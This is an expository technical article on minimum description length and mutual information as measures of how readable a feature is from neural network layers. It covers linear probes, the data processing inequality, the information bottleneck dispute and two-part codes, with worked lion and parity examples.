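# Minimum description length as a measure of feature information and model uncertainty in neural network layers

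## Layers, features, probes and bits

Minimum description length (MDL), an idea from statistics, measures the regularity in a set of data by the number of bits needed to write the data down, including the bits that describe the rule used to shorten them. Neural network researchers use MDL to measure how easily one can read a piece of information, such as whether a photograph shows a lion, from a layer of a network.

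The need for such a measure comes from a puzzle about image classifiers. A classifier passes each picture through a series of layers, and each layer computes new numbers from the ones before it. The picture is the only input, so by the data processing inequality, no layer can hold more information about the picture's class than the picture itself does. Yet in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) found that a simple classifier trained on the output of a deep layer generally predicts the class better than one trained on a shallow layer. They acknowledged that this might look like a contradiction at first glance.

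Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a hex dump, which is the picture file printed out as rows of digits and letters. The hex dump contains all the information in the photograph, but only the photograph helps a person decide whether to run. They concluded that neural networks distill computationally useful representations, and that information content is a separate matter. That seems right, but it doesn't give a unit for measuring usefulness. We can use bits, provided we are careful about what we are counting.

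### Representations, features and probes

Freezing a trained network means holding its weights fixed. Each input then produces a definite vector of activations at each layer, with one number per unit. This vector is the layer's representation of the input, and it can be very long. The first few layers of Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, produce a few million numbers for every picture, so Alain and Bengio had to work with a random subset of them.

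A feature is a property of the input that somebody has recorded as a label: the class of an image, or the part of speech of a word. It need not be the thing the network learned to predict. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a network that judges whether a text is positive or negative in tone, whose layers a researcher then examines for parts of speech. (Many machine-learning papers, Alain and Bengio's among them, use "feature" for the activations themselves, which is a different thing.)

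A probe is a separate model that takes a representation and returns a probability for each possible label. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system. To train a probe, a researcher runs the frozen network over a labelled dataset, stores the representations, fits the probe to one portion of them and tests it on another. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label and then applies the softmax function, which turns the sums into positive numbers that add up to one. Training adjusts only the probe's weights, to reduce its cross-entropy loss, a penalty for giving low probability to the true label. For a linear probe this training problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

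The score on such a test depends on the probe and the probing dataset as well as on the network, as Belinkov points out. Researchers have read a high score as evidence of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of the information, often without defining these words. Some have read a low score as evidence that the information is absent, but the layer might hold it in a form that the particular probe cannot use. The percentage of correct answers does not distinguish between these two cases.

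### Entropy and mutual information in a hundred pictures

Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures, 25 of them with a lion, and the representation is a single unit that is either on or off. The unit is on for 20 of the lion pictures and 5 of the others. It is off for 5 lion pictures and 70 others. We treat these frequencies as the true probabilities, and write Y for the feature (whether a picture has a lion) and R for the representation.

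The entropy of the feature is the average uncertainty about the label before one looks at the representation:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

With probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, the entropy H(Y) is 0.8113 bits. Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, derives the formula by counting. In a long string of N labels, about a quarter will be "lion". There are roughly 2 to the power N × H(Y) such strings, so identifying the actual one takes about N × H(Y) bits. If every picture had a lion, there would be only one possible string and the entropy would be zero. For K labels, entropy reaches its maximum of log₂ K bits when all the labels are equally likely.

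Conditional entropy, H(Y|R), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once we know the representation R. When the unit is on, the probability of a lion is 20/25, so the entropy is 0.7219 bits. When it is off, the probability is 5/75 and the entropy is 0.3534 bits. The unit is on a quarter of the time, so the weighted average is 0.4455 bits.

Mutual information is the difference between the two:

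I(Y;R) = H(Y) − H(Y|R) = 0.8113 − 0.4455 = 0.3658 bits

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when the feature and the representation are independent. It is also symmetric, so knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the representation by as much as knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the feature.

All of these quantities assume an ideal observer. *What Is a Macrostate?* describes entropy as the uncertainty of an ideal observer who knows the true distribution, and mutual information relies on the same assumption. This hardly matters in the lion example, since anyone can learn what one switch means. But with thousands of activations, the relation between representation and label might be too complicated for any probe to find, and the mutual information would be just as high as if the relation were simple.

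### Why a prediction has a length

Codes link prediction to bits. Suppose a sender transmits a string of labels as zeros and ones, with no commas between the codewords. The receiver can split the message correctly if no codeword is the beginning of another. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives such a code for three symbols: 0 for a, 10 for b and 11 for c. Short codewords are scarce because each one rules out many others. Once 0 is taken, no other codeword can begin with 0, which excludes half of all binary strings. In general, a codeword of L bits uses up a share 2^−L of all binary strings, and the shares cannot add up to more than one.

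Probabilities must also sum to 1, so they can be converted into codeword lengths. A label with probability p gets a share p of the total, which makes its codeword −log₂ p bits long. A label with probability 1/2 takes one bit, one with probability 1/4 takes two, and one to which the model gave a probability of 1/1000 takes about ten.

Most probabilities give fractional code lengths, such as 0.32 bits, but a message must contain a whole number of binary digits. If all the labels are encoded as one message, rounding adds at most one bit to the entire dataset, as Blier and Ollivier (2018) note in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. Researchers who work with description length therefore ignore the rounding. They also don't build the codes, because they need only the lengths.

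Cross-entropy is the average of these lengths when a model, such as a probe, supplies the probabilities and the labels are the observed ones. The table gives the cross-entropy of two readers on the hundred pictures. The ideal reader uses the true frequencies. The hesitant probe has learned that "lion" is more likely when the unit is on, but not how much more likely. It gives "lion" a probability of 0.6 when the unit is on and 0.2 when it is off.

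| Picture | Unit | Number of pictures | Ideal reader: probability of the true label | Bits per label | Bits in all | Hesitant probe: probability of the true label | Bits in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | on | 20 | 4/5 | 0.322 | 6.44 | 0.6 | 14.74 |
| No lion | on | 5 | 1/5 | 2.322 | 11.61 | 0.4 | 6.61 |
| Lion | off | 5 | 1/15 | 3.907 | 19.53 | 0.2 | 11.61 |
| No lion | off | 70 | 14/15 | 0.100 | 6.97 | 0.8 | 22.53 |
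| Total | | 100 | | | 44.55 | | 55.49 |

The ideal reader's total, divided by 100, is again the conditional entropy. The hesitant probe needs about 11 bits more. Its less extreme probabilities save bits on the ten awkward pictures, but it loses more than that on the ninety easy ones. An overconfident probe that always gives 0.99 to the likelier label would need 67.74 bits, nearly all of them for the ten pictures it gets wrong. All three readers would guess the same label for every picture, so each has an accuracy of 90 percent.

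No probe can beat the ideal reader on average. Grünwald calls the general result the information inequality: if data follow a distribution P, the code built from P has the shortest expected length, and a code built from any other distribution does worse. The excess is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the true probabilities and the model's. For a probe this gives

cross-entropy = H(Y|R) + the average divergence of the probe's probabilities from the true ones

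The quantity in the table is also what people minimise when they train classifiers, because a cross-entropy loss is a codelength, up to a choice of units. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats, and divides by ln 2 (about 0.693) to get bits. If the loss is an average per example, multiplying it by the number of examples gives the length of the whole message.

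We interpret a codelength by comparing it with a baseline. The usual baseline is the uniform code, which gives each of K labels the same probability and so uses log₂ K bits per label, or 100 bits for the hundred pictures. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Blier and Ollivier report a uniform codelength of 199 kilobits. A slightly better baseline uses the overall frequency of each label but still ignores the representation. It encodes the lion labels in 81.13 bits, which is 100 × H(Y).

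### The sender and the receiver

Blier and Ollivier describe a sender, Alice, who has a set of inputs with their labels, and a receiver, Bob, who has only the inputs. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace the inputs with a network's representations, so Alice and Bob both have the representations but only Alice has the labels.

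The setup is artificial, since no one really needs to send part-of-speech tags to someone who already has the activations. But because the receiver has the representations, the sender only has to encode what they leave uncertain about the labels, and not the pictures or sentences themselves. If the data come from a true distribution, the expected code length per label is at least H(Y|R) for any code. The expected reduction from the label-frequency baseline is therefore at most the mutual information, which is 36.58 bits per hundred pictures in the lion example.

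The figure of 44.55 bits in the table assumes that both parties know the right probabilities before the first label is sent. In practice, the sender gets them by training a probe on the labels, which the receiver doesn't have. Much of the theory of description length deals with this problem. Grünwald observes that after seeing a dataset, one can always design a code that sends all of it as the single digit 1. The parties must therefore agree on the code beforehand, and the sender must use extra bits to transmit anything learned from the labels since then. A valid codelength includes the bits needed to describe the decoder as well as the labels.

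### Where minimum description length comes from

Jorma Rissanen, a Finnish information theorist, proposed the minimum description length principle for time series. In *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, Rissanen (1978) noted that the number of digits needed to write down a series of observations depends on the model one assumes, so one can choose the model that makes the description shortest. This determines both how many parameters the model should have and their values. In *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, Grünwald and Roos (2019) state the general principle that the shortest description of the data provides the best explanation of them.

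Rissanen drew on the work of Andrey Kolmogorov, who in the 1960s defined the complexity of a sequence as the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A very short program can print a string of 10,000 bits that repeats 0001, but there is almost certainly no such program for the results of 10,000 fair coin tosses. With any code fixed in advance, the chance of saving more than 20 bits on those results is below one in a million. A large drawback of Kolmogorov's measure is that no program can find the shortest program for every dataset. Practical MDL therefore looks for the shortest description within an agreed, restricted family of codes, which means it will miss some regularities.

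Rissanen also held that statisticians should not pretend that a true distribution generated their data. Grünwald describes his own views as somewhat milder. This matters for studying layers because mutual information is defined only relative to a true joint distribution, which nobody knows for a real network. With an agreed code, one can compute a codelength for a particular set of labels and representations whether or not such a distribution exists.

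Hinton and van Camp brought the principle to neural networks in 1993 in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They argued that a network generalises well if its weights contain much less information than the outputs it has to learn. Voita and Titov later applied the same approach to probes. More recently, Donoway and colleagues have applied it to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model, to study whether the extra training brings out an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one.

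There are three separate questions about how a layer represents a feature. How much information about the feature does the representation hold, if the relationship between the two is fully known? How long is the rule for decoding the feature, if someone who doesn't know it has to be told it or learn it from examples? And how well does a particular decoder perform, such as a linear probe trained on a thousand labelled pictures?

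## Why later layers cannot gain information about a feature

An ideal reader can never predict a feature better from a later layer than from an earlier one. This is the data processing inequality applied to a network. Write Y for the feature, X for the input, and R₁ and R₂ for the representations at layers 1 and 2. The network computes R₁ from X and R₂ from R₁, which gives a chain:

Y → X → R₁ → R₂

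Each item in the chain depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. (Information theorists call this a Markov chain.) Once we know the picture, for example, the label has no further influence on the activations. For any such chain,

I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;R₁) ≥ I(Y;R₂)

Alain and Bengio put the same result in terms of conditional entropy: with each layer, the uncertainty about the label either stays the same or grows. The theorem requires only that the label and the activations have no connection except through the picture. It therefore holds whichever way the first arrow points, and the chain can start with the label even though people usually label a picture after taking it.

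### The proof

The proof uses conditional mutual information. I(Y;R₂|R₁) is the average number of bits that R₂ adds about Y for a reader who already has R₁. Like ordinary mutual information, it is never negative. By the chain rule, the information in a pair is the information in one member plus whatever the other member adds. We can split the pair of layers in either order:

I(Y;R₁,R₂) = I(Y;R₁) + I(Y;R₂|R₁)

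I(Y;R₁,R₂) = I(Y;R₂) + I(Y;R₁|R₂)

A reader who has R₁ can work out R₂ by running layer 2, and so learns nothing from seeing it. That makes I(Y;R₂|R₁) zero. The two right-hand sides are equal, so

I(Y;R₁) = I(Y;R₂) + I(Y;R₁|R₂)

The last term cannot be negative, which proves the inequality. This term equals the information about the feature that layer 2 loses. The same argument applies to the step from X to R₁, and *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) uses it for networks with any number of layers.

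Alain and Bengio point out that the result also covers layers with randomness, such as dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. The random choice doesn't depend on the label, so R₂ still adds no information about the label once R₁ is known.

### A layer that loses part of a bit

In the earlier example, 25 of the hundred pictures show a lion, and a single unit is on for 20 pictures with a lion and 5 pictures without one. Suppose this unit is layer 2 and layer 1 has three possible patterns of activation.

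| Pattern at layer 1 | Pictures | Pictures with a lion | Unit at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 20 | on |
| B | 10 | 5 | off |
| C | 65 | 0 | off |

Pattern A leaves 0.7219 bits of uncertainty about the label, pattern B leaves one bit, and pattern C leaves none. The weighted average is

H(Y|R₁) = 0.25 × 0.7219 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.65 × 0 = 0.2805 bits

The mutual information is therefore 0.8113 − 0.2805 = 0.5308 bits at layer 1 and, as before, 0.3658 bits at layer 2. Layer 2 merges B and C, which loses 0.1650 bits per picture. Pattern C at layer 1 shows that a picture has no lion, but at layer 2 it is indistinguishable from pattern B, which includes five pictures with lions.

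A layer can merge patterns without losing information about a feature. Suppose instead that pattern B covered 15 pictures, one of which showed a lion, and pattern C covered 60 pictures, four of which did. The probability of a lion would be 1/15 for both, so merging them would lose no information about lions. In general, a layer preserves all the information about a feature if and only if all the patterns in each group it merges have the same label probabilities.

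*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) derives this condition for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a single linear function within each. Merging two regions that share the same linear function may still lose information about the true label, since the pictures in one region might include more lions than those in the other. We therefore need to know the data as well as the network to tell whether a merger is harmless.

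### What the theorem assumes

The theorem compares layers of a network with fixed weights. Each setting of the weights defines a new chain, and the inequality holds within each chain separately. Training changes the weights, so it can raise the information in a deep layer. *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) describes small networks trained on a two-class problem. The deeper layers at first lost much of the information about the label, but the estimated information in those layers rose over a few hundred epochs, or passes through the training data. The input held about 0.99 bits about the label, which no layer could exceed.

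Training the network on labels doesn't give its later layers extra information about the feature. If we freeze the trained network and show it a new picture, the weights reflect how pictures and labels go together in general, but they contain nothing about this picture's label that the picture doesn't already reveal to an ideal reader, who knows the general relationship. The weights are very useful to anyone who doesn't know that relationship, because the layers do part of the decoding.

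The theorem also holds when a network has memorised the labels of its training pictures. If we take the training set as the whole distribution, the ideal reader knows which labels go with each picture, so it could get them from the pictures directly.

The inequality can fail if a layer receives the label by some route other than the input. For example, some procedures for erasing a feature from a layer use the label, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The inequality can also appear to fail when we compare only parts of the network's state, which often happens in networks with skip connections.

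### Skip connections

A skip connection carries activations past one or more layers. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately impractical 128-layer network in which layer 64 received both the output of layer 63 and, through a skip connection, the raw input. At the start of training, linear probes got worse with depth, improved at layer 64, and then got worse again. Even after long training, the network made no use of layers 1 to 63.

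Probe error is not mutual information, but mutual information could jump in the same way. If layers 1 to 63 had destroyed everything about the label, then layer 64 would hold more information than layer 63. This doesn't violate the theorem, because layer 63 is only one branch. The full state at that point is the output of layer 63 together with the input, and the chain is

Y → X → (R₆₃, X) → R₆₄

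The pair in the middle holds exactly as much information about the label as the input does, so layer 64 cannot hold more than the pair.

*The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026) proves a more general result for vision-language-action models, which control robots from images and instructions. If each layer is a function of the one before, then any set of layers contains exactly as much information as its earliest layer, because the set includes that layer and the others can be computed from it. An ideal probe therefore gains nothing from reading the later layers as well, though a practical probe might.

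The same distinction matters for language models. In a transformer, the design behind most of them, the full state at a layer includes a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Attention moves information between positions, so one token's vector can gain information about a feature from its neighbours. A probe that reads one vector at a time has access to only part of the state, so even an ideal probe of this kind can do better at a later layer without contradicting the theorem.

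### Why mutual information hardly varies between layers

If we can reverse a layer's computation, the inequality holds in both directions, so the two layers contain exactly the same information about every feature. Rotating the activations and encrypting with a fixed key are both reversible. Encrypted photographs have the same mutual information with their labels as the originals, because the ideal reader knows which encrypted file corresponds to which picture.

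Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote that this invariance comes at a "high cost". Randomly shuffling a finite set of input patterns does not change their mutual information with the label, so mutual information cannot distinguish a simple rule from an essentially random one. They proposed adding a little noise, which makes the probabilities depend on how close an input is to the boundary between classes. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, argue that a representation for classification should be informative about the class, compressed, robust to small changes in the input, and easy to decide from. They show that mutual information does not capture robustness or ease of decision, since a reversible scrambling can ruin both without changing the mutual information. Mutual information also does not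 account for the length of the decoding rule.

A layer can keep all the information in its input even if it has fewer units than the layer before, because a real number has endless digits and a single activation can in principle encode a whole picture in them. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) considers networks whose activation functions always increase, such as tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. For a finite set of inputs, almost every choice of weights in such a network sends different inputs to different vectors, even when the layers get narrower. Every layer then has the same mutual information with the input, which is the full entropy H(X), and the same mutual information with the label, whether or not the network has been trained.

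If the input varies continuously, the mutual information between the input and a layer is typically infinite, because an activation has infinitely many digits and each further digit gives more information about the input. Information about the feature stays finite, as Amjad and Geiger note, because it cannot exceed the feature's entropy, H(Y). For ten equally common classes, the limit is 3.32 bits, however many activations a layer has.

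ReLU layers are a partial exception, because they turn all negative values into zero. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct small patches of a layer's input from its output in nine image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In seven of the networks, the share of variance recovered fell from about 100 percent at the first layer to between 10 and 40 percent at the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position. These figures are lower bounds, because larger decoders recovered more where the layer had a real bottleneck. A layer can also discard a lot of information about a photograph's background without losing any about its class.

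### The same information with fewer errors

Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, show how processing can help a real classifier when it can't help an ideal one. They prove that no processing can improve the accuracy of the optimal classifier for two classes, which knows the true probabilities. They then study one that has to learn. In their model, each class is a round cloud of points in d dimensions, and the two clouds differ only in their centres. The classifier estimates each centre by averaging N training examples, and assigns a new point to the nearer one. Its error rate is approximately

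Q( √S / √( (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²) + 1 ) )

Here S measures how far apart the centres are relative to the spread of the clouds, and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. With S = 4, ten examples per class and 1000 dimensions, the formula gives an error rate of about 30 percent.

When the points are projected onto 100 dimensions that keep the centres as far apart as before, the same formula, with 100 in place of 1000, gives an error rate of about 10 percent. The discarded dimensions contained only noise, with the same distribution in both classes, so the mutual information with the label does not change. An ideal classifier has an error rate of about 2.3 percent before and after the projection. The learner improves because it has fewer noisy averages to estimate. Turgeman and Tirer also show that one can find a suitable projection from enough unlabelled examples.

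A layer can help a probe in the same way, so measures of usable information, which include only the information a restricted probe can extract, can increase with depth.

### The information bottleneck dispute

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby nevertheless tried to follow mutual information through a network during training. They were testing an idea called the information bottleneck, according to which a good representation keeps what the input reveals about the label and discards the rest. Formally, it minimises

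I(X;R) − β I(R;Y)

where β sets how much one values information about the label relative to compression of the input. They plotted each layer as a point on an "information plane", with I(X;R) on one axis and I(R;Y) on the other.

Their main network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 tanh units, and its input was one of 4096 equally likely binary patterns. They estimated the information by dividing each unit's range into 30 equal bins and counting how often each combination of bins occurred. Over 50 random initialisations, they saw a short fitting phase in which information about the label rose, followed by a much longer compression phase in which information about the input fell. They attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of data. They also believed that compression largely explained how deep networks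 avoid overfitting.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, disputed all of this. They reproduced the compression phase with tanh units, but it disappeared from the hidden layers when they switched to ReLUs. They found the same contrast in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, using a different estimator. Tanh networks showed comparable compression when every update used the full dataset, which removes the random batches. Networks without compression could still generalise well.

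Saxe and colleagues explained the difference with a single hidden unit. When its weight is small, a tanh unit spreads its outputs over many bins. As the weight grows, nearly all the outputs approach −1 or 1 and fall into the two end bins, so the binned information drops to about one bit. A ReLU's output has no upper limit, and its binned information keeps rising with the weight. They did find a more modest form of compression. When some inputs were irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers lost information about those inputs, but during fitting rather than in a separate phase afterwards.

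Amjad and Geiger also challenged the theory, by examining what happens when a network is trained to minimise the bottleneck formula directly. In a deterministic network with continuous inputs, the formula is infinite for almost all weights. With discrete inputs, it is constant over large ranges of weights, where the gradient is zero and gradient descent cannot make progress. They concluded that successful attempts at such training must have worked because they added noise, included the decision rule, or replaced the formula with one that is easier to optimise.

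Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the binned estimates had been tracking clustering. For the 4096 patterns, the true information between the input and any tanh layer is 12 bits throughout training, and the binned curves approach this constant as the bins shrink. The compression was therefore a systematic estimation error. As training brings inputs of the same class closer together, more of them fall into the same bin, which lowers the estimate.

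Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise to every hidden unit so that they could study a quantity that could actually change. Small amounts of noise did little harm, and a digit classifier made about 50 test errors with or without it. In these noisy networks, information about the input did fall in some cases, and its changes followed the clustering. Measuring this information took a lot of computation. For one plot, their theorem required four billion samples to guarantee an error within ten percent of the plot's scale. They used four million after checking that more made no difference.

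### Where the dispute stands

The objections have held up well, but researchers still use the information plane. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) compared five activation functions and again found that the standard version showed compression only for tanh. When the paper replaced it with a measure based on synergy, which is the information that inputs provide together but not separately, it found compression for all five. The new measure may well describe learning better, but it measures a different quantity, so the result doesn't support the original claim.

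In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) avoided the problem of infinite information by using units that are either on or off. The information between the input and a layer of such units is the entropy of the layer's patterns, which can rise or fall but still has to be estimated. A layer with 20 units has about a million possible patterns, and if nearly every sample produces a new one, the estimate approaches log₂ N for N samples, whatever the true value. Nothnagel and Geiger calculate that 10,000 images are enough for only about ten units.

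Within that limit, Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks. In a large majority of their experiments, information about the input ended at least 25 percent below its peak, so compression does occur in these small networks. But the rank correlation between a layer's information and the network's accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86, depending on the dataset and the architecture. They suggest that a layer can compress by discarding either irrelevant details or information it needs for the task. That is plausible, and it means we can't judge from a low I(X;R) whether a layer is any good.

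*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) again reports the two phases, expansion followed by slow compression, in the training of a much larger model, the seven-billion-parameter language model OLMo2 7B. It also reports that, across six model families, models closer to the bottleneck's ideal did better on benchmarks. The paper's estimator scales every activation vector to the same length and assigns it in varying degrees to a set of random directions. This is a softer form of binning, so the compression might again reflect tighter clusters rather than a strict loss of information. The link to performance would then still be interesting, but it would be about the geometry of the activations.

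Estimates of information about a feature have a similar weakness. Suppose a layer gives each of the hundred lion pictures its own vector. If we estimate mutual information by counting how often each vector occurs with each label, we get the full 0.8113 bits, because every vector occurs with only one label. We would get the same estimate after shuffling the labels at random. The estimate relies on a lookup table with a hundred entries but doesn't include the bits needed to write the table down.

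A probe tested on new examples avoids this error. Its cross-entropy is on average at least H(Y|R), so subtracting it from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The bound can be loose, and it does not have to fall with depth. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, trained probes to identify 76 words from the layers of XLS-R, a 24-layer speech model. The estimate from linear probes was highest in the middle of the network. When they instead used all the remaining layers as the probe and trained them further on the same task, the estimate was higher at every layer than with linear probes. This shows that the early layers held more information about the words than a linear probe could extract.

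## Information held and the length of the rule that decodes it

The most direct way to include the cost of a decoder in a codelength is to send the decoder. In a two-part code, the sender first describes a decoder, which is a rule for turning representations into label probabilities, and then encodes the labels with those probabilities. For n labels y₁ … yₙ, representations r₁ … rₙ and a decoder q, the length is

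L = L(q) − Σ log₂ q(yᵢ|rᵢ)

The first term is the model part and the second is the data part. The sender chooses the decoder that minimizes their sum, so a complicated decoder is worth sending only if it saves more bits on the labels than are needed to describe it.

In the earlier lion example, the ideal reader encoded the hundred labels in 44.55 bits, using a probability of 20/25 when the unit is on and 5/75 when it is off. The receiver can see when the unit is on, so the sender can give the receiver both probabilities by stating the number of lions in each group. This takes log₂ 26 + log₂ 76 = 10.95 bits and brings the total to 55.50 bits.

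These probabilities are more precise than they need to be. Suppose the two parties agree beforehand to use only odd sixteenths (1/16, 3/16 and so on up to 15/16), which take three bits each. The nearest values are 13/16 and 1/16. The data part rises by only 0.03 bits, while the model part falls to 6 bits, so the total is 50.58 bits. More generally, according to Grünwald, spacing the allowed values about 1/√n apart is better than spacing them 1/n apart when there are n observations. The wider spacing roughly halves the number of bits needed for each parameter, from log₂ n to ½ log₂ n.

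A linear probe that maps 1,000 activations to 45 parts of speech has 45,000 weights, which take 720,000 bits to encode at 16 bits each. Voita and Titov call such straightforward codes highly inefficient for deep learning models. They instead use a variational code, which assigns fewer bits to weights whose exact values matter little.

The two-part code also counts the bits needed to write down a lookup table like the one described earlier, which is about as many as it takes to send the labels.

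### Why the saving cannot exceed the mutual information

However the sender chooses the decoder, the two parts together form a single code for the labels, which the parties agreed on before seeing them. The earlier limit on the saving from any code therefore applies to the whole message. If the examples are independent draws from a true distribution and E[L] is the expected length, the expected saving per label over the label-frequency baseline is

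H(Y) − E[L]/n ≤ I(Y;R)

This holds even if the decoder overfits by fitting accidental patterns in the labels. Overfitting can push the data part below n × H(Y|R), but on average the model part offsets the shortfall.

We can see where the rest of the mutual information goes by supposing that the sender uses the same decoder q whatever the labels turn out to be. The expected data part is H(Y|R) + D bits per label, where D is the average divergence of the decoder's probabilities from the true ones. This gives

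expected saving per label = I(Y;R) − D − L(q)/n

The gap is therefore the extra bits from using a wrong decoder, D per label, plus the bits needed to describe that decoder, L(q). The sender describes the decoder only once, so L(q) matters less as the number of labels grows.

A large saving and high accuracy both require high mutual information. The blog post *Fano's inequality or why your features have to be informative* calculates that 90 percent accuracy on ten equally common classes requires at least 2.54 of the 3.32 bits of class information. But a representation can hold all 3.32 bits and still need a very long decoder.

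### A parity among a thousand bits

Suppose a representation R has 1,000 units, each independently on or off with equal probability. The feature is the parity of k of these units. Its label Y is 1 if an odd number of them are on, and 0 otherwise. Both labels are equally likely, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Anyone who knows which units matter can determine the label from R, so H(Y|R) is zero. The mutual information is therefore 1 bit for every k.

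Now suppose the receiver knows that the feature is a parity of k units, but not which ones. If the code treats all sets of k units alike, naming the right set takes log₂ C(1000, k) bits, where C(1000, k) is the number of such sets. The labels then take no more bits.

| k | Mutual information (bits) | Bits to name the units | Saving per label with 100 labels | With 1,000 labels | With 10,000 labels |
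|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.0 | 0.90 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 1 | 18.9 | 0.81 | 0.981 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 1 | 77.8 | 0.22 | 0.922 | 0.992 |
| 500 | 1 | 994.7 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.901 |

With 500 relevant units and only 100 labels, the sender uses fewer bits by sending the labels directly. If the receiver doesn't know k either, the sender has to send it. A simple code for whole numbers in Grünwald's tutorial takes 2 log₂ k + 1 bits, which adds 1 bit for k = 1 and about 8 bits for k = 10.

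The length of the rule isn't simply a count of the units it uses. There is only one set of all 1,000 units, so naming it takes no bits once the receiver knows k, the number of units used. Naming a set that leaves out one unit takes 10 bits, the same as naming a single unit.

For k = 10, the number of examples needed to identify the rule is also roughly 78, the same as the number of bits needed to describe it. A wrong set of ten units gives the right parity half the time, so each label rules out about half of the remaining sets. There are about 2⁷⁸ possible sets, so only a few are left after about 78 labels. The online code, which retrains a probe as more labels arrive, relies on this connection between the length of a rule and the data needed to learn it.

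A linear probe cannot use any of this information when k is 2 or more. Each unit is on equally often for both labels, so when all the probe's weights are zero, no small change in them reduces the expected loss. Because the loss is convex, zero weights minimize it. The best linear probe therefore gives each label a probability of 1/2 and needs 1 bit per label, however much data it has. Here D is 1 bit, so the loss from using the wrong decoder equals the mutual information.

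### Layers that shorten the rule

Suppose a network processes the representation with ten relevant units. Its first layer groups them into five pairs, replaces one unit in each pair with the parity of the pair, and copies all the other units unchanged. The feature is now the parity of five units, and naming them takes 43 bits. The second layer replaces one of the five with the parity of all five. The label can now be read from a single unit, which takes 10 bits to name.

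Both steps are reversible because a pair's parity and its unchanged unit determine the unit that the layer replaced, and the same reasoning applies to the group of five. The mutual information with the feature therefore stays at 1 bit. If a third layer output only the label unit, no bits would be needed to specify which unit it is. This layer would discard 999 bits about the input but none about the feature.

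Description length can also rise with depth. If a layer replaces the label unit with the parity of that unit and nine others, the description length goes from 10 bits back up to 78, while the mutual information again stays the same.

The wiring of the network's layers holds the 78 bits that specify which ten units matter. The sender doesn't have to describe this wiring because the receiver already has the output. So the length of a layer's description should limit how much that layer can shorten the rule.

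### An inequality that includes the layer's function

To state this limit generally, we need a code that can describe any decoder. Write K(f) for the length of the shortest computer program that computes the function f. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, define an ideal two-part codelength, which for labels and representations is

C(Y|R) = min over f of [ K(f) − log₂ p(Y|R; f) ]

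Here Y is the whole list of labels, R is the whole list of representations, and f can be any decoder that a computer could run. Shaw and colleagues prove that no other two-part code does better than this on any dataset by more than a constant that does not depend on the data. They call codes that achieve this length universal.

Now let R₁ and R₂ be the representations at two successive layers, with R₂ = g(R₁), and let f₂ be the best decoder for R₂. We can build a decoder for R₁ by first running g and then running f₂. It gives every label the same probability as before, so the data part doesn't change. To describe it, we need a program for g, a program for f₂ and a few fixed instructions for passing the output of one to the other. The best decoder for R₁ is at least as good as this one, so

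C(Y|R₁) ≤ C(Y|R₂) + K(g) + c

where c is the constant length of the connecting instructions. A layer can therefore shorten the ideal description of the labels by at most the length of its own description, plus a constant.

In the parity example, a single layer can replace one of the ten relevant units with the parity of all ten. Describing this layer takes about 81 bits, 78 to name the ten units and about 3 to specify which one to replace, in a language that already has a command for this kind of layer. The inequality is then 78 ≤ 10 + 81. It is slack because the combined decoder identifies the label unit twice, once in describing the layer and once in reading its output.

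The data processing inequality means that a later layer can never be better than an earlier one for an ideal reader. If the reader has to be told the rule, a later layer can be better by at most K(g) + c bits over the whole dataset. This bound does not grow with the number of labels n, so the advantage per label shrinks towards zero, and with enough labels the ideal code agrees with the inequality.

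There is no such limit on how much a layer can lengthen the description, because the layer might destroy the information altogether. If the layer is reversible, then by the same argument applied to its inverse, the description can grow by at most the length of a program that undoes the layer.

### The link to Kolmogorov complexity

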